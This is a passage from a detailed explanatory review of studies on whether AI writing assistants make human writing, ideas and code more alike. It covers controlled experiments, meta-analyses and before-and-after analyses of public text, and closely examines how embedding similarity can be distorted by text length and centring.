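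By this measure, variety in the objects' appearance fell from 0.51 in Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 0.45 in version 3 and 0.40 in version 3.5. FLUX.1 scored 0.42. Real photographs taken by people around the world scored 0.60, more than any of the generators, so fewer errors in the newer models do not fully explain the decline. The Vendi score, which uses embeddings, correlated at 0.56 with this measure but at only 0.06 with variety in how well maintained the objects looked.

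The judging model's mistakes can also change the score. On 240 questions with human answers, Gemini was right 86 percent of the time, GPT-4o 83 percent, Qwen2.5-VL 81 percent and a version of LLaVA 68 percent. Suppose every house in a set is stone, the list has five materials, and the judge's errors are spread evenly over the other four. The true score is 0, but a judge with Gemini's accuracy would produce a score of about 0.20 and one with LLaVA's about 0.48. Errors could also lower the score if a judge tends to default to the most common answer in uncertain cases. Scores from Gemini and Qwen2.5-VL had an average correlation of 0.83 in a smaller comparison, so the rankings of generators and countries are probably more reliable than the individual scores.

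## Experiments with people who write with AI suggestions

Because audits of generated text and images show only what models produce, researchers test whether AI narrows what people write by randomly assigning volunteers to write with or without it. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, so AI is the likely cause of any later difference too large to be explained by chance.

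### Short stories with AI ideas

One of the best-known experiments, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), asked 293 people in the United Kingdom to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. One group of 95 wrote alone. Another 100 writers could request one story idea from GPT-4, and the remaining 98 could request up to five. Each idea was a three-sentence summary that the writer could read but not copy and paste. The software always sent GPT-4 the same request for a given topic, so writers could not change what it was asked.

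In the one-idea group, 82 of 100 writers requested the idea, and in the five-idea group, 93 of 98 requested at least one. Doshi and Hauser kept the writers who declined in their groups, so the results measure the effect of offering ideas, which is probably somewhat smaller than the effect of using them.

Then 600 other people rated up to six stories each, before learning which writers had been able to use AI. The novelty score averaged ratings of how novel, original and rare a story was. The usefulness score averaged ratings of how well the story suited its audience, how feasible it would be to develop into a book, and how likely a publisher was to do so. The table gives the change relative to the group that wrote alone.

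| Measure | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

Access to five ideas raised the stories' average novelty rating from about 3.8 to 4.1 on the nine-point scale, and their average usefulness rating from about 5.0 to 5.5. Readers also found these stories more enjoyable and better written, though not funnier. The writers' ratings of their own stories did not differ significantly between the groups.

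The less creative writers gained most. Before writing, everyone took the Divergent Association Task, the test in which people name ten unrelated nouns. Among low scorers, access to five ideas raised ratings of novelty by 10.7 percent, usefulness by 11.5 percent, and how well written the story was by up to 26.6 percent. High scorers gained little, and the two groups ended up with similar ratings. The test measures talent for stories only indirectly, but low scorers did write lower-rated stories when they worked alone.

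### What the similarity figures are percentages of

Doshi and Hauser scored each story by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the average embedding of the other stories in its group, multiplied by 100. Among stories by people writing alone, the lowest and highest scores were 8.10 points apart. The paper reports the rises of 0.87 and 0.72 points as 10.7 and 8.9 percent of that range, which doesn't mean that the stories became about 10 percent more alike.

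The span is an unreliable basis for comparison because it depends on the two most extreme stories. If the least typical story had scored four points lower, the span would have been 12.10 points and the same rise of 0.87 would have been 7.2 percent of it. The rise is small but unlikely to be due to chance (*p* < 0.001 with one idea and 0.003 with up to five). The scores also depend on OpenAI's embedding model, and the next section describes a later re-encoding of the same stories.

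Doshi and Hauser also measured how close each story was to the AI idea its writer had received, or to a random AI idea on the same topic if the writer had received none. Stories by writers given one idea were 4.29 points closer to that idea than stories by people writing alone were to a random one, a difference about five times the rise in similarity between stories. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the gap suggests that writers followed the AI ideas fairly closely and that GPT-4 gave different writers somewhat different plots.

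Five ideas raised usefulness ratings by more than twice as much as one idea did, but raised similarity slightly less. Suggestions can therefore help each writer more without making the group's work more similar.

### One autocomplete for Indian and American writers

Doshi and Hauser's writers all lived in one country, so their results cannot show whether AI draws one culture's writing toward another's. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 lifelong residents of India and 58 of the United States. Each person wrote four short pieces in English, of at least 50 words each: descriptions of a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, and a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave.

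Thirty-six of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, wrote with autocomplete. Whenever they paused for a tenth of a second, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words, which appeared in grey after the writer's text. The writer could accept them with the TAB key or keep typing. GPT-4o's instructions included the topic but not the writer's country. In a preliminary check, the model gave Western suggestions by default and Indian ones once the text mentioned something Indian.

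Participants accepted 12.3 percent of the 12,015 suggestions, but AI text made up an average of 53 percent of Indian participants' essays and 42 percent of American participants' essays.

Both groups finished tasks faster with autocomplete. Indians took an average of 180 seconds per task instead of 278, or 35 percent less, and Americans took 161 seconds instead of 232, or 30 percent less. These reductions did not differ significantly. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because Indians' writing speed per accepted suggestion was lower. But dividing speed by the number of accepted suggestions puts the group that accepts more at a disadvantage, and leaving out essays with more than seven accepted suggestions only partly solves this.

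Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Indian participants got less from each suggestion because they had to correct more of them. Indians changed at least one suggestion in 63.5 percent of tasks and Americans in 59.4 percent. Agarwal and colleagues call this difference significant, but they tested it on 100 random resamples of the same tasks, and with enough resamples almost any difference would turn out significant.

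### How the design shows the direction of convergence

Without AI, Indian and American essays on the same topic had an average cosine similarity of 0.48. When both groups used the autocomplete, it was 0.54. The essays converged, but the similarity scores don't show whether Indians wrote more like Americans, Americans wrote more like Indians, or both wrote more like a third style.

The experiment can separate these possibilities because some people from each country wrote without AI, and their essays serve as fixed reference points. If Indian essays written with AI are closer to unassisted American essays than unassisted Indian essays are, the Indian writing must have moved toward the American. Comparing American essays with unassisted Indian essays in the same way shows how far the American writing moved toward the Indian.

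The table gives each increase in similarity as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Essays compared | Increase over essays without AI (*d*) |
|---|---|
| Indians with AI and other Indians with AI | 0.26 |
| Americans with AI and other Americans with AI | 0.33 |
| Indians with AI and Americans with AI | 0.44 |
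| Indians with AI and Americans without | 0.22 |
| Americans with AI and Indians without | 0.12 |

With autocomplete, Indian writing moved toward unassisted American writing by 0.22, and American writing moved toward unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. The American shift suggests that some of the convergence is general, as it would be if autocomplete made everyone's essays more generic. The evidence for a pull toward Western writing is that Indian writing moved further.

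That evidence is weaker than the paper's title implies. Agarwal and colleagues don't report a test of whether 0.22 and 0.12 differ by more than chance. The Indian participants also let GPT-4o write more of their text, so their style might have shifted more even if the suggestions were equally close to both groups' styles. Agarwal and colleagues answer that heavier reliance on AI is a cultural difference and should be counted as part of the effect. This is reasonable for the total effect on Indian writing, but it doesn't establish how Western the style of the suggestions was. Comparing essays with equal shares of AI text would help settle that.

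The significance tests also overstate the strength of the evidence. The baseline average for Indian and American essays comes from 2,784 pairs, but only 53 people wrote the essays, and pairs that share an author are not independent.

A second test measured how well a simple statistical classifier could identify an author's country from an essay's embedding. It was right 90.6 percent of the time for essays written without AI and 83.5 percent for those written with it, so most of the national difference remained. On the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55 percent of the time. Emails about leave rarely mention dishes or festivals that would reveal the writer's country, so the drop suggests a change in style, though it is based on only 65 AI-assisted emails.

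Better grammar does not seem to explain the change, because an automatic checker found no significant fall in Indian participants' errors. On average, the vocabulary of each Indian essay went from less varied than the Americans' to about equally varied, even though the Indian essays as a group became more alike.

### Details missing from the AI-assisted essays

Agarwal and colleagues also looked for changes in the content of the Indian participants' essays. One person who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, who used the autocomplete, mentioned lamps and fireworks, but also new clothes, gifts and a time "filled with happiness and warmth", which could describe almost any holiday.

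The essays on biryani differed in a similar way. A participant writing without AI described preparing it in the Malabar style with nutmeg and eating it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney. A participant writing with AI praised its "rich flavors and spices", although that essay did name Hyderabadi biryani. Different people wrote the essays in each pair, and Agarwal and colleagues did not count how often such details disappeared, so the examples only illustrate the loss.

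They did count what people chose to write about. The first food that GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. None of the 24 Indians without AI chose sushi, compared with 3 of the 36 with it. Christmas was the choice of 3 of the 24 and 5 of the 36, nearly the same share. Indian public figures appeared in 13 of 24 essays without AI and 16 of 36 with it. Chance could easily produce differences of this size. Most participants ignored the first suggestion and wrote about what they had in mind, so the autocomplete may have affected their descriptions more than their choices. If so, their essays would resemble the templated stories that Bhatt and colleagues described, with generic text around a local subject.

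### Base models, tuned models and questions

The kind of assistant also matters. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) hired 38 experienced writers, all native English speakers, to write argumentative essays of about 300 words on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer completed one essay alone, one with the base model GPT-3 and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had further trained with human feedback. This produced 100 essays of each kind. When writing with a model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations. They had to do this at least five times per essay but did not have to accept any of the suggestions.

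Although the writers used the two models almost equally, the essays differed. The writers accepted about 70 percent of each model's suggestions, and the models wrote about a third of the text.

| Measure | Alone | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between essays' key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of key points that were distinct | 79% | 78% | 74% |

GPT-3.5 first summarised each essay as a list of key points. The overlap score measures how much wording two lists share in the same order. The figures in the second row come from counting the points after grouping those with similar wording. Writing with InstructGPT increased the overlap by 8 percent compared with writing alone. GPT-3 had no significant effect, and the difference between the two models was significant.

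Because the software recorded every keystroke, Padmakumar and He could separate the writers' own text from the models'. The writers' phrases were about as varied as when they worked alone. The repetition came mainly from phrases that InstructGPT contributed, such as "on animal welfare when humans", which appeared 12 times. When a writer asked for continuations, InstructGPT's five options overlapped with one another almost twice as much as GPT-3's (0.20 compared with 0.11).

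This result fits the evidence that post-training narrows a model's answers, and it shows that the narrowing carries over into text that people chose to keep. The experiment cannot show which stage of post-training was responsible, because InstructGPT's training included both supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning.

An assistant can also ask questions instead of supplying text. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas were more varied after an AI had questioned them than before. When the assistant made suggestions instead, the effect appeared to depend on the task. Some of the added variety may have come from people filling in the details of their ideas, but the result suggests that people can work with an AI without their ideas converging.

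### Ideas in place of prose

Essays can become more alike in wording even if their ideas still differ. Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, asked for lists of ideas instead. They recruited 36 people and analysed the results of 33. Each person had eight minutes per task to think of ideas that nobody else would have, such as ways to make a stuffed toy more fun or consequences of a fog that hides everything but people's feet. Participants used ChatGPT for half of the tasks and Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards by the artists Brian Eno and Peter Schmidt with advice such as "Turn it upside down", for the other half.

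The participants produced 1,271 ideas. With ChatGPT, they listed more ideas, in more detail and from more categories, but felt less responsible for them. Different people's ideas were more alike with ChatGPT than with the cards, while the ideas within one person's list were equally varied with both. Anderson and colleagues infer that ChatGPT gives many people similar ideas without limiting each person to a single line of thought.

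ChatGPT users converged more than card users, but nobody in the experiment worked without a tool, so part of the gap could come from the cards making people's ideas more varied than usual. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much ChatGPT users converged relative to people using neither.

The choice of comparison may also explain the most prominent result in the other direction. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues showed more than 800 volunteers examples of creative uses for an object, such as a tyre or a shoe, and asked them for a new use. In the control groups, all the examples came from earlier participants. In the other groups, a few or many came from GPT-3.5. Each new human idea became an example for the next participants in the same group, so the researchers could follow how ideas changed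 over time.

Seeing many AI examples made the group's ideas more varied and made that variety grow faster, but it did not make individual ideas more creative. Seeing only a few AI examples had no such effect. Labelling the examples as AI did not change the overall results.

Everyone in this experiment saw examples, whereas Doshi and Hauser's control group saw none. Examples from other people can also narrow ideas, especially when those people saw examples from the same group. The result is therefore good evidence that AI examples can narrow a group's ideas less than human examples do, but not that AI makes ideas more varied than they would be with no examples. Participants also could only read the AI's ideas, not ask it for more. People commonly encounter AI text this way, and the effects may differ from those of writing with a chatbot.

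### How large the effect is across studies

These experiments use different tasks, models and measures, so their numbers are hard to compare directly. A meta-analysis converts such results to a common scale and averages them. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), de Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people creating with AI, using a statistical model that allows for several effects coming from the same study.

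On average, AI made people's output slightly more alike. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an effect of *d* = 0.334. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, an average piece made with AI would be more similar to others than about 63 percent of the pieces made without AI. The effect was statistically significant, and publication bias did not explain it.

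Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, a news report on the research, that convergence was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. It was weaker in open-ended tasks, such as finding uses for a paperclip. A few studies also gave people a new task after they had stopped using AI, and their work still tended to be more alike. De Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary, but if it holds up, studies that only compare AI-assisted texts miss part of the effect.

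An earlier meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger loss. It estimated that working with AI reduced the variety of ideas by 0.86 on nearly the same scale. The estimate rests on six effects from four studies. Two of the effects come from Doshi and Hauser, and another appears to come from a comparison between stories by people and stories by 60 models, which would not test people working with AI. Without the most extreme effect, the estimate falls to 0.66.

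The true average could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.40 and 1.33, the 95 percent confidence interval for all six effects. De Rooij and Biskjaer's figure is just below that range and comes from ten times as many effects, so it is the better guide. An average also doesn't show how much the effect depends on the assistant and the comparison. The result for GPT-3 was null, and Ashkinaze and colleagues found an increase in variety.

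### Individual gain and collective loss

Holzner and colleagues also estimated that people who worked with AI produced more creative work than people without it, by 0.27 on the same scale. Laypeople gained 0.65, while participants from universities or business showed no clear gain. Like Doshi and Hauser's results, this suggests that less skilled people benefit most. More skilled people who use AI may contribute to the loss of variety without improving their own work.

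The gain of 0.27 and the loss of 0.86 are each measured relative to the spread of their own scores, so the difference between them does not show that the loss outweighs the gain. Similarity scores often lie close together, so a shift that is large by this standard can be small in absolute terms. Whether the gain is worth the loss also depends on how much people value variety, which none of these experiments measured.

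For some purposes, good ideas are worth having even if they are less varied. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared students' ideas for products costing under $50 with ideas from GPT-4. Consumers were more willing to buy the AI's products on average, and the AI's ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top 10 percent. Rewriting the students' ideas in the AI's style made no meaningful difference, so persuasive wording did not explain the advantage. The AI's ideas were slightly less novel than the students' and much more alike.

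A company that needs one good product might accept repetition among a model's ideas, because its profit depends on its best idea and it can discard the rest. But if its competitors use the same model, they may all arrive at similar products. Companies that want to explore a whole market also lose more from repetition. Terwiesch and colleagues compared AI alone with people alone, so their results apply most directly to companies that use a model's ideas with little editing.

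The gain in novelty could also shrink as more people use AI. Each of Doshi and Hauser's readers saw at most two stories on the same topic, so they had little chance to notice repetition. A teacher or editor who read a hundred stories based on GPT-4's ideas might find the later ones less novel. Doshi and Hauser call the conflict between each writer's interest and the group's a social dilemma. Their experiment measured the gain to individual writers and the loss to the group, but did not run long enough for writers or readers to react.

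### From short tasks to a culture

The tasks were short, at eight sentences, 50 words, 300 words or eight minutes. Doshi and Hauser think a three-sentence idea might have less influence on a longer story. A novelist might consult an AI hundreds of times, and Padmakumar and He warn that writers may respond differently after repeated use. Participants also wrote on a few assigned topics. Outside an experiment, much of the variety in writing comes from people choosing their own subjects, and an autocomplete that standardises descriptions of Diwali doesn't change how many people write about it.

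In most of these experiments, everyone with AI used the same model, and Doshi and Hauser's writers could not word their own requests. The experiments therefore probably show more convergence than would occur among a public that uses several chatbots in different ways. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) argues that several specialised assistants might expose writers to a wider range of ideas, though they could also be distracting. Switching between companies may add less variety than expected, since Wenger and Kenett found that models from different developers gave similar answers to creative tasks.

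Participants also had different motives from people writing outside a study. They were mostly volunteers or people paid a fixed amount, and their work had no audience beyond the study. A journalist or novelist has more reason than a participant to remove a stock phrase, because they have a reputation to protect, while someone writing a routine email has less, because writing is not their only task.

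The assistants in these experiments, which ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, are also older than current systems. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most research treats AI as a helper to a human author, while newer systems can do much of the writing themselves. Padmakumar and He traced the loss of variety to the text the model contributed. If the same is true of newer systems, people who let AI write whole drafts will produce more similar work than those who accept only occasional phrases.

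## Public writing before and after ChatGPT

Experiments with volunteers show that AI can make a group's writing more alike. To find out whether published writing has changed, researchers compare text that people posted before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The researchers did not assign writers to use or avoid AI, so other changes over the same years could also explain a difference.

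### Writing complexity on Reddit, Patch and arXiv

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies of seven datasets, with more than 880,000 texts in all. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

The first part is a time series, starting in January 2018, of 318,490 stories from the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, 379,583 local news articles from Patch and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers on arXiv. The researchers scored each text on five measures of complexity: two indices of how varied its vocabulary is, the ratio of distinct words to all words, the number of words that occur only once, and the average distance between grammatically linked words. They calculated how much the scores varied between texts each month. A low variance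 means that the month's texts were about equally complex, even if their subjects differed, so the study does not measure whether plots or opinions converged.

The statistical model allowed for an immediate change when ChatGPT came out and for a different trend afterwards.

| Platform | Trend in variance before ChatGPT | Immediate change | Change in trend afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Falling | None detected | Downward |
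| Patch | Rising slightly | Sharp fall | Downward (*p* = 0.049) |
| Reddit | None detected | None detected | Downward |

Both the paper's discussion and Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a press summary, describe a sharp drop at ChatGPT's release, but only the Patch data show one. Gradual adoption would not produce an instant drop, and the Patch data end a year after the release. The changes in trend are more consistent. On arXiv, the variance was already falling before ChatGPT and fell almost three times as fast afterwards.

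Sourati and colleagues also estimated how much of each month's text AI had written, using a detector that flags unusually predictable text. They then tested whether adding this share to past variance improved predictions of later variance. It did for arXiv and Reddit, but not for Patch. This method, called a Granger causality test, can show that one measure helps to predict another, but not that it causes it. The Reddit result is also fragile, because the model fitted 41 coefficients to 62 months of data, only 24 of which came after ChatGPT's release.

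Variance fell faster after ChatGPT's release, as the homogenisation argument predicts. But the time series has no comparison group, since ChatGPT became available to writers on all three platforms at once, so it cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in who posts.

### The same texts rewritten by a model

In a separate experiment, Sourati and colleagues had three models rewrite each of 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 arXiv abstracts from before ChatGPT. The table gives the change in the variance of complexity for two neutral instructions.

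| Model | Instruction | arXiv | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | Rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro | Improve syntax and grammar | −18% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | Rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Improve syntax and grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | Rephrase | −29% | −50% |
| Llama 3 70B | Improve syntax and grammar | +23% (not significant) | −24% |

The paper gives the range of significant reductions as 21 to 50 percent, though one was 18 percent. Ten other instructions to GPT-3.5, such as to make the text clearer or more formal, mostly had similar effects. The effect was less consistent on other kinds of text. Variance fell by about half or more for many rewrites of US congressional speeches, but hardly changed when GPT-3.5 rephrased students' essays.

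The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning. Across all the datasets, 87 percent of the cosine similarities between originals and their rewrites were above 0.95. Four of the researchers also rated 20 pairs of Reddit texts for similarity of meaning and gave them an average of 2.97 out of 3.

Because the experiment compares the same texts before and after rewriting, the rewriting must have caused the change. But no author chose whether to use a model or put back a phrase it had removed, so the results don't show how much public writing changed. If a tenth of writers used a model that cut the variance in their texts' complexity by 30 percent without changing the average, the variance across all published text would fall by only 3 percent. If the model also shifted the average, the difference between its users' average and everyone else's would add variance, and the total could rise.

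### What rewriting hides about authors

The remaining two studies examined whether a rewritten text still reveals who wrote it. Sourati and colleagues trained classifiers to predict authors' traits, such as age, political party and personality, then tested them on original and rewritten texts. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score for political party fell from 0.66 to 0.59, compared with 0.49 for guessing. The score for age fell most, from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 for guessing. The average drop across traits was about 0.06.

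After GPT-3.5 rewrote the texts, the classifiers more often mislabelled authors as older, male, Democratic or less empathetic.

These results show that rewriting disrupts the cues that existing classifiers use, but not that the information is gone. The classifiers learned only from original texts, and one trained on rewritten texts might recover some of the information.

The third study looked at individual cues, and some of the losses it reports are small. Extraverts used slightly more pronouns in the original texts, but the correlation fell from 0.064 to 0.055 after rewriting. The paper counts this cue as lost because the correlation was no longer statistically significant. Other cues disappeared more clearly, including the link between gender and negative emotion words, while the link between religious words and a concern for moral purity stayed as strong.

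### AI's favourite words in 34 languages

Most research on AI's influence on public writing covers English. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for words that AI overuses in news text in 34 languages. For each language, he gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021 and had it write the rest. He compared the words it used with those in the original second halves. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones.

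Many of the words the model overused had similar meanings across languages. Verbs meaning "emphasise" or "highlight" were among its most overused words in 24 languages, and adjectives meaning "innovative" were in 18.

Juzek next measured how often the 20 words the model overused most in each language appeared in news from 2023 and 2024. These words were on average 15.1 percent more frequent than in 2020 and 2021, while comparison words, which the model used about as often as people did, became 4.5 percent less frequent. The overused words became more common in 26 languages and less common in eight, including Persian and Japanese. The largest rise was 89 percent, in Romanian, and the rise in English was 25.5 percent.

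The timing fits AI influence, but the mix of news sources also changed between years, and Juzek could not adjust for this because the sentences did not identify their sources. In ten languages with older data, some of the words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT. The list also reflects one company's models. Claude Haiku's preferences in English were similar to GPT's (correlation 0.85), but Gemini's were less similar (0.46).

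More frequent use of 20 words does not by itself show that writing has become less varied. Newspapers could all use "emphasise" more often and still differ as much as before in their other words, subjects and opinions. Juzek says the results do not imply that languages are already becoming more similar overall.

### Similar code, different solutions

Wording and ideas are easier to separate in computer code. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to 285 machine-learning competitions on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Many of the programs set a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable. Programmers have long favoured 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42 percent when ChatGPT came out to 92 percent in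 May 2026.

Burtch compared the programs within each competition, using counts of short code sequences to measure similarity in literal wording and embeddings designed for code to measure similarity in approach. After ChatGPT's release, the programs' wording grew steadily more alike, but the similarity of their approaches did not change significantly. The convergence was strongest in details that programmers rarely specify to an AI, such as variable names, and absent in the choice of machine-learning algorithm.

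The contrast between wording and approach is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The margins of error for the two estimated trends overlap, and competitions with more AI-generated comments had more similar wording and somewhat more similar approaches. Competitors also have a strong incentive to find a solution nobody else has. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer shared ideas from shared phrasing, and Burtch applies that warning to the broader claims that AI is homogenising human thought.

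### A petition site that launched its AI tool in stages

None of these time series includes a group without access to AI. The petition website Change.org came close to providing one in October 2023, when it gave users in the United States, Britain and Canada a tool that drafts a petition from a short description. Australians got the tool eleven weeks later. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) uses this delay to estimate the tool's effect. It compares how petitions changed in the three countries with how they changed in Australia, a method called difference-in-differences. The method assumes that the countries would have followed parallel trends without the tool, as they had before it.

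The average cosine similarity between petitions from the same country and week rose by 0.056, or 23 percent, from a starting value of 0.240. The researchers estimate that AI wrote more than half of the petitions in the countries with access. Independent raters judged petitions produced with access to the tool to be better written and more persuasive, but these petitions were no more likely to attract comments or signatures.

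This is the strongest causal evidence from published text, because Australians could also use ChatGPT and lacked only the site's own tool. Everyone with the tool used the same model, as in most of the writing experiments, and this probably exaggerates the convergence. The tool also increased the median petition's length by 49 percent, from 110 words to about 164, and text length can affect the similarity score, as a retracted finding about Reddit shows.

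### Conservative comments that seemed to converge

In August 2026, Fengming Liu of the University of Chicago posted a paper claiming that conservatives on Reddit, but not progressives, had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. The paper used six million comments from two political forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal, where users label themselves as left or right. In November, Liu withdrew the claim in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026). Liu and Shu traced the error in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026).

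The measured similarity of right-wing users' comments in r/AskConservatives was falling before ChatGPT and then levelled off. The original analysis projected the earlier decline past December 2022 and attributed the gap between the projected and actual values to AI. But the average length of these users' comments followed the same pattern, falling from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 and then staying about the same.

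Length mattered because of how Liu made the embeddings. Liu used DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare texts, to produce a list of numbers for each token, then averaged these lists over the whole comment. All such embeddings share a large component, so even two random comments had a cosine similarity of about 0.92. Averaging over more tokens cancels more of what is particular to a comment and leaves the shared component, so longer comments tend to look more similar.

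A simplified calculation shows how similarity rises with length. Suppose each token's vector is the sum of a common part and an independent random part of equal magnitude. Two texts of *n* tokens then have an expected cosine similarity of about *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 0.91 for 10 tokens and 0.99 for 150, even if the texts are unrelated. The rise is smaller for real comments because their tokens are related. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that length is not the root cause, and that averaging blurs a long text most when its meaning shifts between parts.

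### The truncation test and the length-only placebo

Liu and Shu measured the effect of length alone by cutting 20,000 comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. The commenters and threads were the same at every length. Average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150, an increase eight times as large as the supposed effect of AI on conservatives.

They then estimated how much of the published result could be explained by comment length. For each group and month, they replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length from any group and any month. This placebo, a null comparison that the original study lacked, kept the mix of lengths but removed any connection with the original authors, politics or date. In the real data, similarity rose by 0.0089 more among the conservatives than among the progressives. In the placebo data, it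 rose by 0.0072 more, which is 81 percent of the real difference.

The remaining 19 percent is not evidence of a smaller effect of AI, because once Liu and Shu removed the part of each series that the placebo predicted, the difference between the two groups was well within what chance would produce (*p* = 0.48). A simulation that cut a single pool of comments to the lengths observed in each group and month reproduced a similar share of the original effect, 78 percent.

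For the corrected measure, they sorted comments into five length bands, compared comments only within the same band, and weighted the bands equally. The difference between conservatives and progressives was no longer significant with DeBERTa or with either of two models trained to compare texts. They repeated the analysis with one of those models, mpnet, on all six million comments and got an estimate of 0.00.

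The original measure showed a rise in similarity of 0.96 standard deviations among the conservatives. Liu's reanalysis corrected this to 0.13, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.21 to 0.48, so any rise the correction missed was probably much smaller than the original estimate. When he used only 2021 and 2022 as the period before ChatGPT, similarity rose for both left-wing and right-wing users of r/AskConservatives, and slightly more for the left-wing ones. The data therefore give good grounds for rejecting a specifically conservative response to AI, but weaker grounds for concluding that nothing changed in that forum.

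The original result had held up under several statistical methods, including different time intervals and matched groups of users. But these checks all used the same faulty similarity scores, so they did not reveal the error.

The one large convergence in the corrected data came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Left-wing and right-wing comments in both forums grew more alike between 2019 and 2022. In r/AskConservatives, the squared distance between the average left-wing and right-wing embeddings fell by almost 90 percent. After 2022, the distance stayed flat there and rose slightly in r/AskALiberal.

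### Longer answers on Stack Exchange

Liu and Shu repeated the tests on 575,000 answers from eight sites in the Stack Exchange network, where users answer each other's questions. On two technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, similarity on the DeBERTa measure jumped by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release. Taken alone, this jump would suggest homogenisation by AI.

Answers on the technical sites had grown longer, from an average of 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux. The length-only placebo produced jumps of 1.9 and 2.1 standard deviations, slightly larger than those in the real data. After the correction for length, none of the three embedding models showed that the sites had become more homogeneous.

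The false signal appeared on Reddit when comments stopped getting shorter and on Stack Exchange when answers got longer. Embedding models also differ in how sensitive they are to length. In the Reddit truncation test, similarity rose from 0.452 to 0.612 with BGE, a model trained to compare texts, but stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with mpnet. On Stack Exchange, length barely affected BGE's scores. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a model insensitive to length on one set of texts will be insensitive to it on another.

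### How a common correction reversed a real effect

When embeddings all point in a similar direction, a standard remedy is centring, which subtracts the collection's average embedding from each text's embedding. Researchers usually then renormalise, or rescale each result to a length of 1. Liu and Shu tried this on the 293 stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which some writers could see story ideas from GPT-4.

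Before centring, all three embedding models showed that stories by writers offered one AI idea were more alike than stories by people writing alone. This supports Doshi and Hauser's finding. Length may still explain some of the difference, since the AI-assisted stories were 10 to 17 percent longer. With length controlled, the DeBERTa estimate was smaller and only borderline significant (*p* = 0.06).

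After centring and renormalising, the effect reversed with all three models, so the AI-assisted stories appeared less alike. This happened because these stories were closer to the overall average, both because they were more typical and because the groups with access to AI supplied two-thirds of the stories in that average. Subtracting the average left them with short vectors that mostly reflected small, unrelated differences. Renormalising then scaled these vectors up to full length, which magnified those differences.

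A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose that after centring, two AI-assisted stories are at (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1), and two unassisted stories are at (0.4, 0.3) and (0.4, −0.3). The AI-assisted pair is 0.14 apart and the unassisted pair 0.60, so the AI-assisted stories are much more alike. But cosine similarity depends only on direction. It is 0 for the AI-assisted pair and 0.28 for the unassisted pair, so by this measure the unassisted stories are more alike.

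Centring alone does not affect results based on distances between texts, because it subtracts the same vector from every text. Liu and Shu measured each story's squared distance from the average of the other stories in its group, without renormalising, and recovered the original effect with all three models.

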